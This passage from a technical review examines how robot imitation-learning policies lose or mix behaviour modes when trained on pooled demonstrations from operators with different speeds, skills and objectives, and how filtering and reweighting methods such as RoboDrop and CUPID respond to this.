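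To recover the neglected routes, Blessing and colleagues train 50 such experts, each specialising in different data, and a network that picks an expert for each observation. This works well when every route is acceptable. But each expert favours the data it can fit most easily, so a single expert trained on the vase data would probably favour whichever operator moved more consistently. With many experts, both operators' styles return, and the policy again picks between them according to the data. If the robot's owner wanted the vase protected, a policy with a perfect diversity score would then pass too close to it half the time.

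### Diffusion policies that settle on one mode

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, found that diffusion policies often fail to keep both routes, though in principle they should. Their main test was Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. They started the block half a turn from its target, so that clockwise and anticlockwise pushes were equally good, and paired each demonstration in a training batch with its mirror image. They trained ten policies differing only in random seed. On average, 97.6% of a policy's runs went in its favoured direction, and eight of the ten policies never used the other direction in 50 runs. The favoured direction varied from seed to seed.

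The team then calculated the ideal corrections directly from the demonstrations, and these did produce both directions in roughly equal numbers, so the fault lay in what the network had learned. From 256 noise samples, the ideal calculation reached 174 different demonstrated chunks, while the trained policies reached 2.6 on average. Zhang, Chen and colleagues think that because training pairs noise with actions at random, the network learns the blended early guess and fails to separate the routes as the noise falls. Small chance differences in training would then push it towards one direction.

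Their remedy matches each action in a batch with a nearby noise sample. On Push-T, this cut the favoured direction's share from 97.6% to 65%. A real humanoid robot that could use either arm went from always using the same one to using each half the time, though success fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on the other.

If operators' objectives behaved like the two directions, an engineer who trained twice on the same even mixture of fast and careful demonstrations could get a fast robot the first time and a careful one the second. The engineer might not notice the change from the success rate. The standard Push-T policies covered 95% of the target area despite having lost a direction, and every mode in these experiments was equally good by design.

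In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) offer a different reason why policies show only one mode. Across 28 benchmarks, they compared flow policies with single-answer policies built on the same networks, and found a clear difference on only a few tasks, mostly ones that need high precision. When they averaged 64 samples from a flow policy into one action, success on a simulated kitchen task fell only from 99% to 97%, so the samples can't have been far apart. They attribute the single mode to sparse data. Two demonstrations rarely show different actions from almost identical observations, so a policy can learn to switch abruptly between actions as the observation changes. Their single-answer policies completed the kitchen tasks in about as wide a variety of orders as the flow policies.

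The two accounts are fairly compatible. Datres and colleagues estimate that Push-T has close to one mode per observation on average across the dataset, but a few starting positions could easily have two without changing that average much. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested such a position and made sure the data included both directions. For most observations in sparse data, the abrupt switching that Pan and colleagues describe seems more likely. The robot's priorities might then depend on trivial details, such as where the box started, if those details differed between the two operators' recordings.

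### Switching styles between chunks

Each action chunk usually starts from fresh noise, so it may follow a different plan from the last one. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give the example of an arm that is passing above an obstacle when a new chunk arrives with a plan to go below it. Switching to the new plan requires a violent acceleration. *SEAM* (2026) attributes such switches to the independent noise behind each chunk. *Noise-Space Attribution and Control of Chunk-Boundary Artifact* (2026) supports this: changing the noise while keeping the observation fixed altered the disturbance at the chunk boundary and, in some settings, the outcome of the task.

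Switching between operators' styles could again make the arm move fast while passing close. For example, one chunk might leave the arm moving at 40 cm per second, and the next, learned from the slow operator, might steer it towards a gap of 2 cm before it has slowed down. The risk is greatest near the start, where the operators' paths overlap.

An older remedy executes the average of overlapping chunks, which reintroduces mode averaging. Black and colleagues tested it on 12 simulated tasks involving throwing, catching and balancing. The demonstrations came from several expert policies that shared a goal but had learned different ways to reach it. Averaging did poorly even when the policy computed chunks without delay. On real robots with an extra 100-millisecond delay, it made the arms oscillate so much that they triggered a protective stop.

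Their own method, real-time chunking, fixes the actions that the arm will carry out while the policy computes the next chunk. It then steers the rest of the new chunk towards the old plan, more weakly for actions further ahead. They applied it to π0.5, a recent VLA, on six two-armed tasks such as folding shirts and lighting a candle. The robot completed more of the work per minute than when it stopped between chunks, and added delays did not slow it down. *ODE Policy* (2026) goes further and computes each action from the one before, so that movements stay continuous across chunks. These methods hold the robot to the plan it has begun, so if the first chunk begins a fast, close pass, they help the robot complete that pass smoothly.

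### Where the term behaviour collapse comes from

In *GRAPE*, Zhang and colleagues take the term "behaviour collapse" from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* by Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), who wanted a language model to find and fix its own mistakes. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer a mathematics problem, told it that its solution might contain an error, and had it answer again without telling it whether the first answer was right.

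Kumar and colleagues first tried fine-tuning on recorded corrections. They paired the model's wrong answers with right ones and trained it to write the right answer after the wrong one. In another version, they added pairs in which both answers were right, to discourage the model from making right answers wrong. They also developed SCoRe, a method based on reinforcement learning.

| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
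|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The model in the third row scored 55.0% on both attempts because its second attempt neither fixed any wrong answers nor made any right answers wrong. Kumar and colleagues call this behaviour collapse. The model had learned to give a good first answer and then revise it little or not at all, which fitted the recorded corrections well enough but was useless as self-correction.

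Every example had the same objective, a correct answer, so a conflict of values did not cause the collapse. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers directly, collapsed in much the same way. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to two strategies that can earn equal reward on the training problems: improving a poor first answer, or giving the best answer at once and leaving it alone. SCoRe discourages the second strategy. It first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, then adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

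The study therefore supports part of what *GRAPE* takes from it, namely that fine-tuning on recorded examples can leave a model with one narrow, ineffective behaviour. It does not support the claim that conflicting values among demonstrators cause this collapse. If anything, it shows that collapse can happen even when the objective is unambiguous.

### Collapse in vision-language-action models

Later robotics papers use "collapse" for several different things. *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses "action mode collapse" for a problem that arose when a vision-language-action model, started from a single demonstration, was trained further with reinforcement learning. The model's attempts grew more alike, and its success rate levelled off too early. Training on the 512 most varied of 1,024 attempts worked about as well as training on all of them, and much better than collecting only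 512. Because the attempts narrowed during reinforcement learning, after cloning, this result is not evidence about the effects of mixed demonstrations.

Narrowing the range of behaviour can also be an improvement. In *Many Ways to Succeed*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how similar a VLA's attempts were as reinforcement learning went on. For both models they tested, the attempts as a whole became more alike but the successful ones became more varied, while success rose from 41% to 75% for π0 and from 52% to 77% for π0.5. Before this training, the cloned π0 could often complete a task if given enough tries (up to 256), but good attempts were hard to elicit. In *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026), different noise similarly led a pretrained VLA to varied movements in the same scene, some successful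 and some not. These models still had a range of behaviours, but nothing in the sampling favoured the good ones.

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "information collapse" in which a vision-language-action (VLA) model ignores its instruction. This happens when the camera image alone is enough to predict the task in the training data, so the instruction adds no information. A robot with this fault could fail to respond to "keep clear of the vase" even if somebody had written it.

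Only one of these later papers comes close to the situation that *GRAPE* describes. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) fine-tunes a VLA on its own successful attempts in difficult scenes. Because different demonstrations of the same scene can train the policy towards conflicting actions and undermine imitation, it keeps only one attempt per scene, the shortest. This removes the conflict but favours speed over other objectives, so in the example of the two operators and the vase, it would discard every careful pass.

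## What mixing operators costs in controlled experiments

Three studies with human demonstrations help to show how much a real policy loses when engineers pool several operators' recordings. The operators differed in skill, speed and habit, but as far as the records show, they all had the same objective, to finish the task.

### Adding less skilled operators

For *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues recorded six people steering simulated robot arms with their smartphones. They divided the six by experience into pairs called "better", "okay" and "worse". Each person gave 50 demonstrations of Square, a task in which the arm picks up a square nut and places it on a rod. The better pair averaged about 9 seconds per demonstration, the okay pair 13 and the worse pair 18. The recordings are part of robomimic, a public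 collection that researchers still use.

The team trained two kinds of cloned policy. Plain cloning chose each action from the current observation alone, while a recurrent policy also used information from earlier steps. The table gives the percentage of attempts at Square that succeeded within 25 seconds (20 seconds in the last row).

| Training data | Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Recurrent policy |
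|---|---|---|---|
| Worse pair | 100 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Okay pair | 100 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Better pair | 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Worse and okay pairs | 200 | 28.7 | 55.3 |
| Worse and better pairs | 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Okay and better pairs | 200 | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

Adding the worse pair's demonstrations to the better pair's doubled the training set, yet plain cloning lost 12 points. The recurrent policy gained 7. Each figure is the mean of only three training runs, and the two results for this mixture varied by about 6 points between runs. The recurrent policy's gain would be weak evidence alone, but it also gained when the team combined the other pairs, while plain cloning gained almost nothing from any combination.

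Memory may not account for all of the difference, although Mandlekar and colleagues recommend policies that use history. The two models also had different networks and training examples. Plain cloning used a simple network with two layers of 1,024 units, trained on separate observations. The recurrent policy used an LSTM, a type of network with an internal memory, which had 400 units per layer and trained on sequences of ten steps. Both models used the same learning rate and described the next action with a mixture of five bell curves, so plain cloning did not have to average everything into a single action.

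The recurrent policy also cleared its memory every ten steps, or half a second, so it could not use the start of an attempt to stay with one operator's style. Half a second is long enough to estimate the arm's speed, which might help to separate quick operators from slow ones. That is only a guess, and one result counts against a simple version of it. When the team added velocity or joint readings to the observations, the recurrent policy did much worse, perhaps because it overfitted to them.

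Replacing the mixture of bell curves with a single predicted action also lowered the recurrent policy's success on the six operators' data, with a relative drop of 58% on a two-arm task. This fits the earlier account of mode averaging.

### What a demonstration is worth

The mixed sets were twice as large as the sets from single pairs, so these results combine any harm from mixing with the benefit of more data, which can be large. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reproduces published robomimic figures in which the recurrent policy's success rate rose from 67.3% to 84.0% when the number of demonstrations from one experienced operator doubled. The worse pair's data added less than half as much.

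Guo and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing training sets of equal size. They trained recurrent policies on between 12 and 100 demonstrations, drawing different shares from robomimic's better and worse pairs. For the main comparisons on Square, they repeated the training 24 times at each size. They gave each trained policy 100 attempts of up to 200 seconds and recorded when each attempt first succeeded, so they could score the same attempts under any shorter time limit.

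Their main measure is the data multiple, which is how many times as many demonstrations one training set needs to match another set's success rate. To calculate it, they convert each success rate s to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), and fit a line for each kind of training set:

log-odds of success = c + β ln N

Here N is the number of demonstrations, β is a slope that all the sets share, and c is a constant for each set. If c is lower for the worse pair, its policies need more demonstrations to reach the same height, by a factor of

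k = exp((c_better − c_worse) / β)

On Square, β is about 1.6, so doubling the demonstrations roughly triples the odds of success. In one training run, the two lines were 0.73 apart horizontally, which gives k = exp(0.73), or about 2.07. Across all the runs, k averaged 1.55 with the usual 25-second limit, so about 62 demonstrations from the worse pair were as useful as 40 from the better pair.

The shared slope is a simplification, because the better pair's line was somewhat steeper. If the slopes really differ by the observed average, the multiple would grow by about 31% between 12 and 100 demonstrations, so the figure of 1.55 is best read as a summary for training sets of roughly this size.

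A longer time limit changes the multiple greatly on Square but much less on Can, where the arm moves a drink can from one bin to another.

| Time limit | Data multiple for the worse pair, Square | Data multiple for the worse pair, Can |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| 40 seconds | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| 100 seconds | 1.11 | 1.61 |
| 200 seconds | 1.08 | 1.58 |

On Square, most of the apparent difference in quality was a difference in speed. With 100 demonstrations, policies trained on the worse pair succeeded in 35% of attempts within the usual limit of 25 seconds and 52% within 100 seconds. Those trained on the better pair only went from 55% to 57%. The slow policies were largely copying their demonstrations, since the worse pair's were 1.93 times as long as the better pair's. Thirteen of the worse pair's 100 demonstrations lasted more than 25 seconds, so a policy that copied one of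 them perfectly would have run out of time.

The value of these demonstrations therefore depends on what the robot's owner wants. Each is worth about two thirds of a better demonstration to an owner who needs the nut in place within 25 seconds, and about nine tenths to one who can wait 100 seconds. The better pair is still preferable for an owner who wants as many nuts placed per hour as possible, because even with the longer limit, the slow policies achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of running time.

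Guo and colleagues also use the multiples to compare what the two pairs would cost to hire. Under the 25-second limit, the worse pair needs about three times as much recording time to replace 40 of the better pair's demonstrations, because they must record more of them and each one takes longer. Hiring the worse pair would save money only if they earned less than a third of the better pair's hourly rate. With a 100-second limit, the threshold rises to 47%.

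Speed explains less of the gap on Can than on Square. Extending the time limit from 25 to 100 seconds removed 75% of the gap on Square, measured as ln k, but only 24% on Can. Something other than slowness made the worse pair's Can demonstrations less useful, and the experiment does not show what it was. The Square result also held for a diffusion policy. With 100 demonstrations, training on the better pair's data gave 75% success within 25 seconds, compared with 62% for the worse pair's. Within 100 seconds, the rates were 76% and 75%.

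### What a half-and-half mixture costs

The data multiple also makes it possible to ask whether mixing has a cost of its own. Suppose each demonstration kept the value it has in a training set from its own pair. On Square, with the 25-second limit, a half-and-half set would then be worth

0.5 + 0.5 / 1.55 = 0.82

better demonstrations for each demonstration it contains. It would need 1 / 0.82, or 1.22, times as many demonstrations as a set from the better pair alone. The measured multiple was 1.37. On average, mixed sets needed 13% more demonstrations than predicted, with a 95% interval from 6% to 21%.

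This excess stayed between 13% and 14% for every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, while the gap between the pairs nearly disappeared as the limit increased. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, the half-and-half policies succeeded in 47% of attempts, against 52% for policies trained only on the worse pair. Replacing half of the inexperienced operators' recordings with experienced operators' recordings therefore lowered the success rate by 5 points, with an interval from 1 to 9. With 24 demonstrations, the two kinds of policy had almost identical totals.

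The mixed policies scored 8 points below the average of the two single-pair results. With unlimited data, an ideal clone would match the operators' average, but each pair supplied only 50 demonstrations to the mixed set, so some loss is unsurprising. If demonstrations from one pair had not helped the policy learn the other pair's style, its success rate should have been close to the average for policies trained on 50 demonstrations from one pair. Interpolating between the published results for 24 and 100 demonstrations puts that average at about 29%. The mixed policies succeeded 47% of the time, so much of what they learned from one pair carried over to the other pair's style.

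One possible cause of the excess was the sampling rule. As in the corridor example, longer recordings supply more training steps, and the worse pair's demonstrations provided 66% of the training sequences in a half-and-half set. Guo and colleagues tested this by training another 576 policies, half with the usual sampler and half with one that picked a demonstration with equal chances and then a starting point within it. The excess was 15% with the usual sampler and 14% with the equalised one, so unequal weighting was not the main cause. Weighting also cannot explain why the mixed policies did worse than those trained only on the worse pair's demonstrations, because the predicted value of a mixed set lies between the values of the two pairs, however they are weighted.

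The evidence for an excess is weaker beyond Square. On Can, the excess was 9%, with an interval from 1% to 17%. For the diffusion policy, the estimates were about 11% at 25 seconds and 7% at 100 seconds, but both intervals included zero. That experiment used only two dataset sizes and eight training runs. The recurrent policy gave an equally uncertain result when the team tested it at the same small scale, so the diffusion result doesn't show that better action models avoid the excess.

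Mixing demonstrations from different operators can lower a policy's odds of success even when the operators are experienced. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on one operator from the better pair alone had odds of success about 1.8 times as high as policies trained on both. The slope of the fitted lines suggests that the pooled set would have needed nearly 50% more demonstrations to match them, although the interval around this estimate is wide. Both operators were skilled, but policies trained on one typically finished in 7.6 seconds and policies trained on the other in 11.2. Mixing operators with different habits may therefore do as much harm as mixing operators with different levels of skill.

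The results for individual pairings are harder to interpret. Combining one better and one worse operator produced an excess of about 30% in two pairings, an excess of about 5% in another, and a saving of about 15% in the fourth. The two pairings with the largest excess included the same inexperienced operator, whose demonstrations were far less useful than their partner's. Because the prediction values both operators' demonstrations equally, much of this variation probably reflects one person's weak data rather than a clash between styles.

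The worse pair's recordings can still be worth keeping. Guo and colleagues found that adding them to an existing set of better demonstrations raised success in every case they measured. For example, adding 40 of them to 40 better demonstrations helped as much as another 18 better ones would have, though their separate value suggested 26. These policies were all recurrent, so the result is compatible with the earlier loss in plain cloning.

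### Removing differences in speed

Guo and colleagues think the excess is consistent with Shi and colleagues' explanation, that operators move at different speeds. Suppose two operators follow the same path, one twice as fast as the other. If the policy predicts fixed-length action chunks, the fast operator's next chunk covers twice as much of the path. The policy therefore trains on almost the same camera images paired with two different action chunks.

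Shi and colleagues reduce this conflict with an Action Rate Model, a small network that predicts how much the robot should move in the next chunk. To measure the movement in each recorded chunk, they scale every component of the gripper's motion to between −1 and 1 and add up the absolute values. They train the model to predict this total from the camera images by minimising squared error, so for similar images it learns the demonstrators' average speed. They freeze the part of the network that processes images, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual recordings.

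The trained model then edits the demonstrations. If a normal chunk has T actions, the program looks at each moment in a recording for the number of actions L whose total movement comes closest to the prediction:

L = the value that minimises |predicted movement − movement in the next L actions|

It searches only between 0.5T and 1.5T to limit the damage from a bad prediction. Finally, it interpolates those L actions into exactly T actions, and the policy learns from the result. This slows down fast recordings and speeds up slow ones without changing the path.

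The team tested this on a real two-armed robot running GO-1, a vision-language-action model initially trained on a 10% sample of a large demonstration collection. They scored each step of a task as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the people running the trials did not know which policy they were testing.

| Where the team evened out the speeds | Pour water | Fold shorts | Make sandwich | Wipe table | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
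| Nowhere | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Initial training only | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

The rise from 0.46 to 0.53 is about as large as the gain the team got from using 2.5 times as much initial training data. With the full collection, the average rose from 0.58 to 0.64. In separate tests on wiping a table and making a sandwich, 60 edited demonstrations gave better results than 120 unedited ones.

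These gains are useful, but they are indirect evidence about mixing operators. Shi and colleagues did not compare one operator's data with several operators' data, and their method also removes variation in speed within a single person's recordings. In addition, on three of the four tasks, a grasp that succeeded but took too long received only half marks. If the edited data made the robot quicker, some of the improvement may have come from finishing grasps in time for full marks.

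The method also assumes that variety in paths is worth keeping. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Luo and colleagues that varied the shapes of the demonstrated paths and ignored their speed. As variety increased, success often rose at first and then fell, so speed is unlikely to be the only harmful difference between demonstrations.

Shi and colleagues say their method is unsuitable for dynamic tasks such as table tennis, where success depends partly on the speed of a movement. The method also needs a controller precise enough to follow the altered movements, and it leaves pointless pauses and other bad habits in the data.

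Speed can also be part of an objective. Suppose two operators follow the same path 2 cm from the vase, one at 40 cm per second and the other at 10 cm per second, and a chunk lasts one second. The slow operator supplies four times as many training steps, so the average prediction is 16 cm of movement per chunk. With the limits on L, the edit makes the fast recordings safer by slowing them to 20 cm per second, but it makes the slow ones unsafe by speeding them up to 15 cm per second. An arm that brakes at 50 cm per second squared can stop within 1 cm from the slow operator's original speed, but it needs 2.25 cm from the edited speed, which is more than the 2 cm gap.

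This problem arises only where the operators' situations look alike. If careful passes always followed a visibly different path, the Action Rate Model could learn a different speed for them.

### When the operators' aims do differ

Nobody assigned the operators in these studies different aims, and researchers mainly measured whether the robot finished and how long it took. Mandlekar and colleagues leave safety measures to future work, so a policy that finished more often by passing closer to obstacles would have scored higher. In a direct test, the same skilled operators would record a task once for speed and once for care, and researchers would pool the recordings without labels and count collisions as well as successes.

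Robomimic includes one small dataset in which a person pursued two aims. For each of 100 starting positions on the Can task, Mandlekar and colleagues had one experienced operator record two demonstrations, one putting the can in the correct bin and the other picking it up and tossing it out of the robot's workspace. The demonstrations therefore differed in intended outcome but not in operator skill.

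A clone that reproduced the average would put the can in the bin half the time. The reported success rates were 64% for plain cloning and 70% for the recurrent policy, but these came from the best of 40 checkpoints in each training run, with 50 attempts per checkpoint. If every checkpoint had a 50% chance of success, luck alone would raise the best of them to about 65%, so the results are fairly close to what averaging predicts. Some other methods also received a reward for each successful demonstration, and the best of those reached only 75%. However, the difference between completing a task and deliberately failing it is much cruder than a difference in how operators weigh time against the risk of a collision.

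In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) assigned competing objectives to experts that were computed policies, not people. They used three small simulated environments with a limited set of positions and moves. In one environment, one expert collected only gold and the other only gems. The team measured how far each cloned policy was from the Pareto front, the set of policies that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another.

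Over 100 trials, policies trained separately on each expert's data reached the front, but policies trained on the pooled data never did, however much data they had. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also prove that pooling can be this harmful even with unlimited data, by constructing a problem in which another policy beats the pooled clone on every objective by a third of the highest possible score. The same thing happened in the corridor when creeping was both faster and safer than the clone's mixture of rushing and inspecting.

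Their remedy is to train a separate policy for each expert and share data between experts only in situations where no two of them have acted differently. In these environments, this method needed less data than training each policy without any sharing. The basic version requires knowing which expert supplied each recording, and robot training data often lack that information.

This is the clearest experimental evidence that conflicting objectives can cause harm, but it comes from experts that follow their objectives perfectly. People also vary in skill and habit, which makes the conflict harder to detect and may change how much harm it does. The paper illustrates the problem with one driver who values speed and another who values safety, but its experiments do not include driving. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) tests autonomous driving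 scenarios, starting from two datasets that reflect different preferences. The goal is to generate a range of compromises between these preferences, so that a user can choose one while the system is running.

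## Filtering and reweighting demonstrations

The simplest way to deal with mixed demonstrations is to drop some of them or make some count more than others. Both methods multiply each demonstration's contribution to the cloning loss by a weight. Filtering uses only the weights 0 and 1, while reweighting allows other values. The rest of the training stays the same, so this works with almost any policy, but choosing the weights is difficult.

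Suppose the two operators with the box and the vase recorded 50 demonstrations each, and an engineer wants to keep only the good ones. A filter for short episodes keeps the fast operator's demonstrations, and a filter for clearance from the vase keeps the careful operator's. A filter for success, defined as the box arriving, keeps all 100. The table uses the earlier figures for time and risk to show what an ideal cloned policy would achieve after each filter. As before, λ is the number of lost seconds that would be as bad as one collision.

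| Filter | Time per pass | Chance of collision | Cost if λ = 50 | Cost if λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short episodes | 6 s | 4% | 8.0 | 46 |
| Success | 9 s | 2.5% | 10.25 | 34 |
| Clearance | 12 s | 1% | 12.5 | 22 |

Filtering helps either owner if the filter matches that owner's objective and hurts if it doesn't. Choosing a quality score therefore means choosing an objective, which in most published methods is task success. Reweighting also can't create behaviour that nobody recorded, such as the creeping that beat the cloned policy in the corridor example.

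Some scores measure quality indirectly. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by smoothness, on the grounds that untrained users make too many corrections and abrupt adjustments. It reports higher success after filtering, including with recordings by older adults at a retirement facility. But an operator who makes small corrections to stay clear of a vase could also get a poor score.

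Engineers make similar choices about whole datasets. *OpenVLA* (2024) trained an open vision-language-action model on a mixture that was 10% DROID, but removed DROID for the final third of training to protect the final model's quality, because the model was still poor at predicting DROID's actions. The paper suggests that a larger share or a larger model might be needed to fit the dataset's diversity. The low accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether DROID was hard to fit because of its many scenes or because its 50 collectors worked in different ways.

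### Agreement with trusted demonstrations

*RoboDrop* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a few demonstrations that someone has checked, usually ten per task. It then estimates whether learning from each remaining demonstration would help the policy predict the checked ones.

The estimate uses gradients. An example's gradient describes how its loss would change if the model's parameters changed slightly, and training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. After a small training step of size η on an example with gradient g, the loss on the checked demonstrations changes by about

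change in loss ≈ − η × (g · g_ref)

where g_ref is the gradient from the checked demonstrations. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning from the new example also improves predictions on the checked ones. If they point in opposite directions, it makes those predictions worse. Xu and colleagues score each example by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so that unusually large gradients don't dominate.

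RoboDrop compares each moment with the ten checked moments that look most similar, among those with a matching instruction. It doesn't use a single average gradient as the standard because reaching for a nut and lowering it onto a rod require different movements. It scores every moment once during a trial training run and averages the scores over each demonstration. It then discards the demonstrations with the lowest averages and trains a fresh copy of the model on the rest.

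The main comparison covers four simulated tasks from robomimic: Can, Lift, Square and the two-armed Transport. Each task has 300 demonstrations, 100 of them from the more skilled operators. Every filter discarded half of the candidates. The table gives success rates in per cent. Behavior Retrieval, which measures similarity to the checked demonstrations, was the best of the four rival filters on average.

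| Filter | Can | Lift | Square | Transport | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.00 | 99.67 | 29.67 | 12.00 | 52.34 |
| Behavior Retrieval | 90.67 | 99.67 | 61.33 | 30.67 | 70.59 |
| RoboDrop | 93.33 | 100.00 | 64.67 | 40.67 | 74.67 |

Success on Lift was already almost perfect without a filter. On the other three tasks, filtering raised average success from about 37% to 66%. Behavior Retrieval achieved about four fifths of RoboDrop's overall gain, so most of the benefit did not depend on comparing gradients.

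Xu and colleagues did not test discarding a random half of the demonstrations on these tasks. This matters because all the policies for a task trained for the same number of steps, so halving the data roughly doubled how often the policy saw each remaining demonstration. *CuraEval* (2026), a comparison of filtering methods on data from operators of mixed skill, notes that the smoothness study's policy comparison also lacks a random subset. Xu and colleagues did test random removal in another experiment, where they had corrupted 10% of the demonstrations themselves. Random removal left average success at about 88%, while RoboDrop raised it to 93%.

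On a real robot, RoboDrop raised success from 35% to 67.5% over four tasks, with 20 attempts at each. Non-experts had recorded a fifth of the demonstrations. In the robomimic and real-robot tests, the operators differed in skill, but nobody gave them different aims.

With mixed objectives, the engineer would be indicating which behaviour is wanted by choosing the checked demonstrations. For the real-robot tests, the team checked them for unintended collisions and redundant motions, and a wide swing around a vase could easily look redundant. Skilled operators in the Square data approached from the left, the front or the right. When all ten checked demonstrations came from the right, RoboDrop kept 10 of the 17 other skilled demonstrations from the left and 35 of the 37 from the front. When the team chose the ten at random, it kept 12 of 14 from the left. This tolerance is useful if all three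 approaches are acceptable, but for an owner who wanted to exclude close passes, ten careful examples might not be enough to remove them.

RoboDrop can also automatically set how many demonstrations to discard, by testing whether their scores form one group or two. If there are two, it treats the lower-scoring group as unreliable. When Xu and colleagues gave it only skilled operators' recordings, it still found two groups in 9 of 36 tests.

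### Influence on the policy's success

The loss on checked demonstrations is only a substitute for what engineers usually want, a policy that succeeds. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate each demonstration's effect on success more directly. They train a policy on all the data, run it, and record which runs succeed. They then estimate how much each training step affected the probability of each action in those runs. If all runs have the same length H, a demonstration's influence is

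influence = average over runs of (R / H) × Σ (over actions in the run) Σ (over steps in the demonstration) effect of the step on the action

where R is 1 for a successful run and −1 for a failed one. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely. The effects come from an approximation based on the slope and curvature of the training loss, so the team doesn't have to retrain the policy without each demonstration in turn.

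In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle, either by sliding it or by picking it up and moving it first. Both strategies worked when the operators recorded the demonstrations, two thirds of which used sliding. The team then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. Policies trained on data filtered or selected with CUPID succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. A filter that favoured predictable movements did not solve the problem, because it rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as lower in quality.

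Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, also filter by results. They train a classifier to distinguish a policy's successful runs from its failed ones and use it to decide which demonstrations to keep. They report gains of 15 to 35 percentage points. But the classifier needs examples of both outcomes, so Agia and colleagues could not use it for the bin, where every run had failed.

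Filtering does not always help. On Square, Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration made policies worse, whereas RoboDrop discarded half of them and more than doubled success. Agia and colleagues trained single-task diffusion policies, starting from about two thirds of the demonstrations, while Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision-language-action model. A pretrained model may need fewer examples of a task, which could explain the difference, but neither team tested this.

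CUPID's formula also makes the objective easy to change. An engineer could replace R with −(time + λ × number of collisions). In the vase example, a λ of 50 should favour the fast demonstrations and a λ of 1,000 the careful ones. But collisions are rare. A policy that mixes the two operators evenly would hit the vase in 2.5% of its runs. Agia and colleagues used 25 runs in their real-robot experiments, and with that many there is a 53% chance of seeing no collision. Without a collision, the score would depend only on time and would favour the fast operator, however much the owner valued the vase. With 100 runs, the number used in simulation, the chance of seeing no collision falls to 8%.

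### Quality scores learned from ratings

People can also rate demonstrations directly, but rating a large dataset takes a long time. In *Learning to Discern*, Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) therefore train a model on a small set rated good, okay or bad, then use it to score the rest. They divide each recording into short segments and note each segment's position, since the same movement may be useful early on and a mistake later. The model learns to give higher scores to segments from better-rated demonstrations. They then keep the new demonstrations with the largest share of segments that score like those from demonstrations rated good.

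In a test on Square, the program used ratings of three operators' demonstrations to filter those of three other operators. Of the 50 demonstrations it selected, 39 had good ratings. A policy trained on all 50 succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a random selection and 46% for a selection based on the true ratings.

Each rating in the training half came from a single person, so the model could have learned that person's habits instead of quality. The result with new operators suggests that it learned something more general. Speed may be part of what it learned, because the more experienced robomimic operators were also faster.

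This method could in principle learn any objective that the raters apply consistently. If they rated careful passes as good, the model could learn to favour keeping clear of the vase, provided its input showed where the vase was. But if one rater valued speed and another safety, and the engineer pooled their ratings without recording who gave them, the ratings would mix unlabelled objectives just as the demonstrations do.

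### Guiding operators during collection

Filtering after collection wastes the time that people spent recording. Gandhi and colleagues tried to get more consistent demonstrations in the first place. They train five policies on one skilled operator's demonstrations, and compare each new operator's actions with the policies' predictions:

compatibility = 1 − min((predicted action − operator's action)² / limit, 1), if the five policies agree

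compatibility = 1, if they disagree

Disagreement suggests that the original data did not cover the situation, so any action there counts as useful new information. New operators watch examples of the original style and then record their own demonstrations, while a green or red indicator shows whether each action is compatible. The system rejects a demonstration if more than 5% of its steps have zero compatibility, and shows the operator where the differences were greatest.

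The team tested this on a real robot that had to tip a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The original policy succeeded 60% of the time. After four people had each added five demonstrations without guidance, the average success rate fell to 30%. With five guided demonstrations from each person instead, it rose to 85%. Everyone did the unguided session first, so practice may account for part of the difference. In a simulated task, the team randomly assigned 16 people to give either guided or unguided demonstrations. The original policy succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.6% after adding unguided demonstrations and 15.7% after adding guided ones. Filtering the unguided demonstrations afterwards gave a success rate of only 9.7%.

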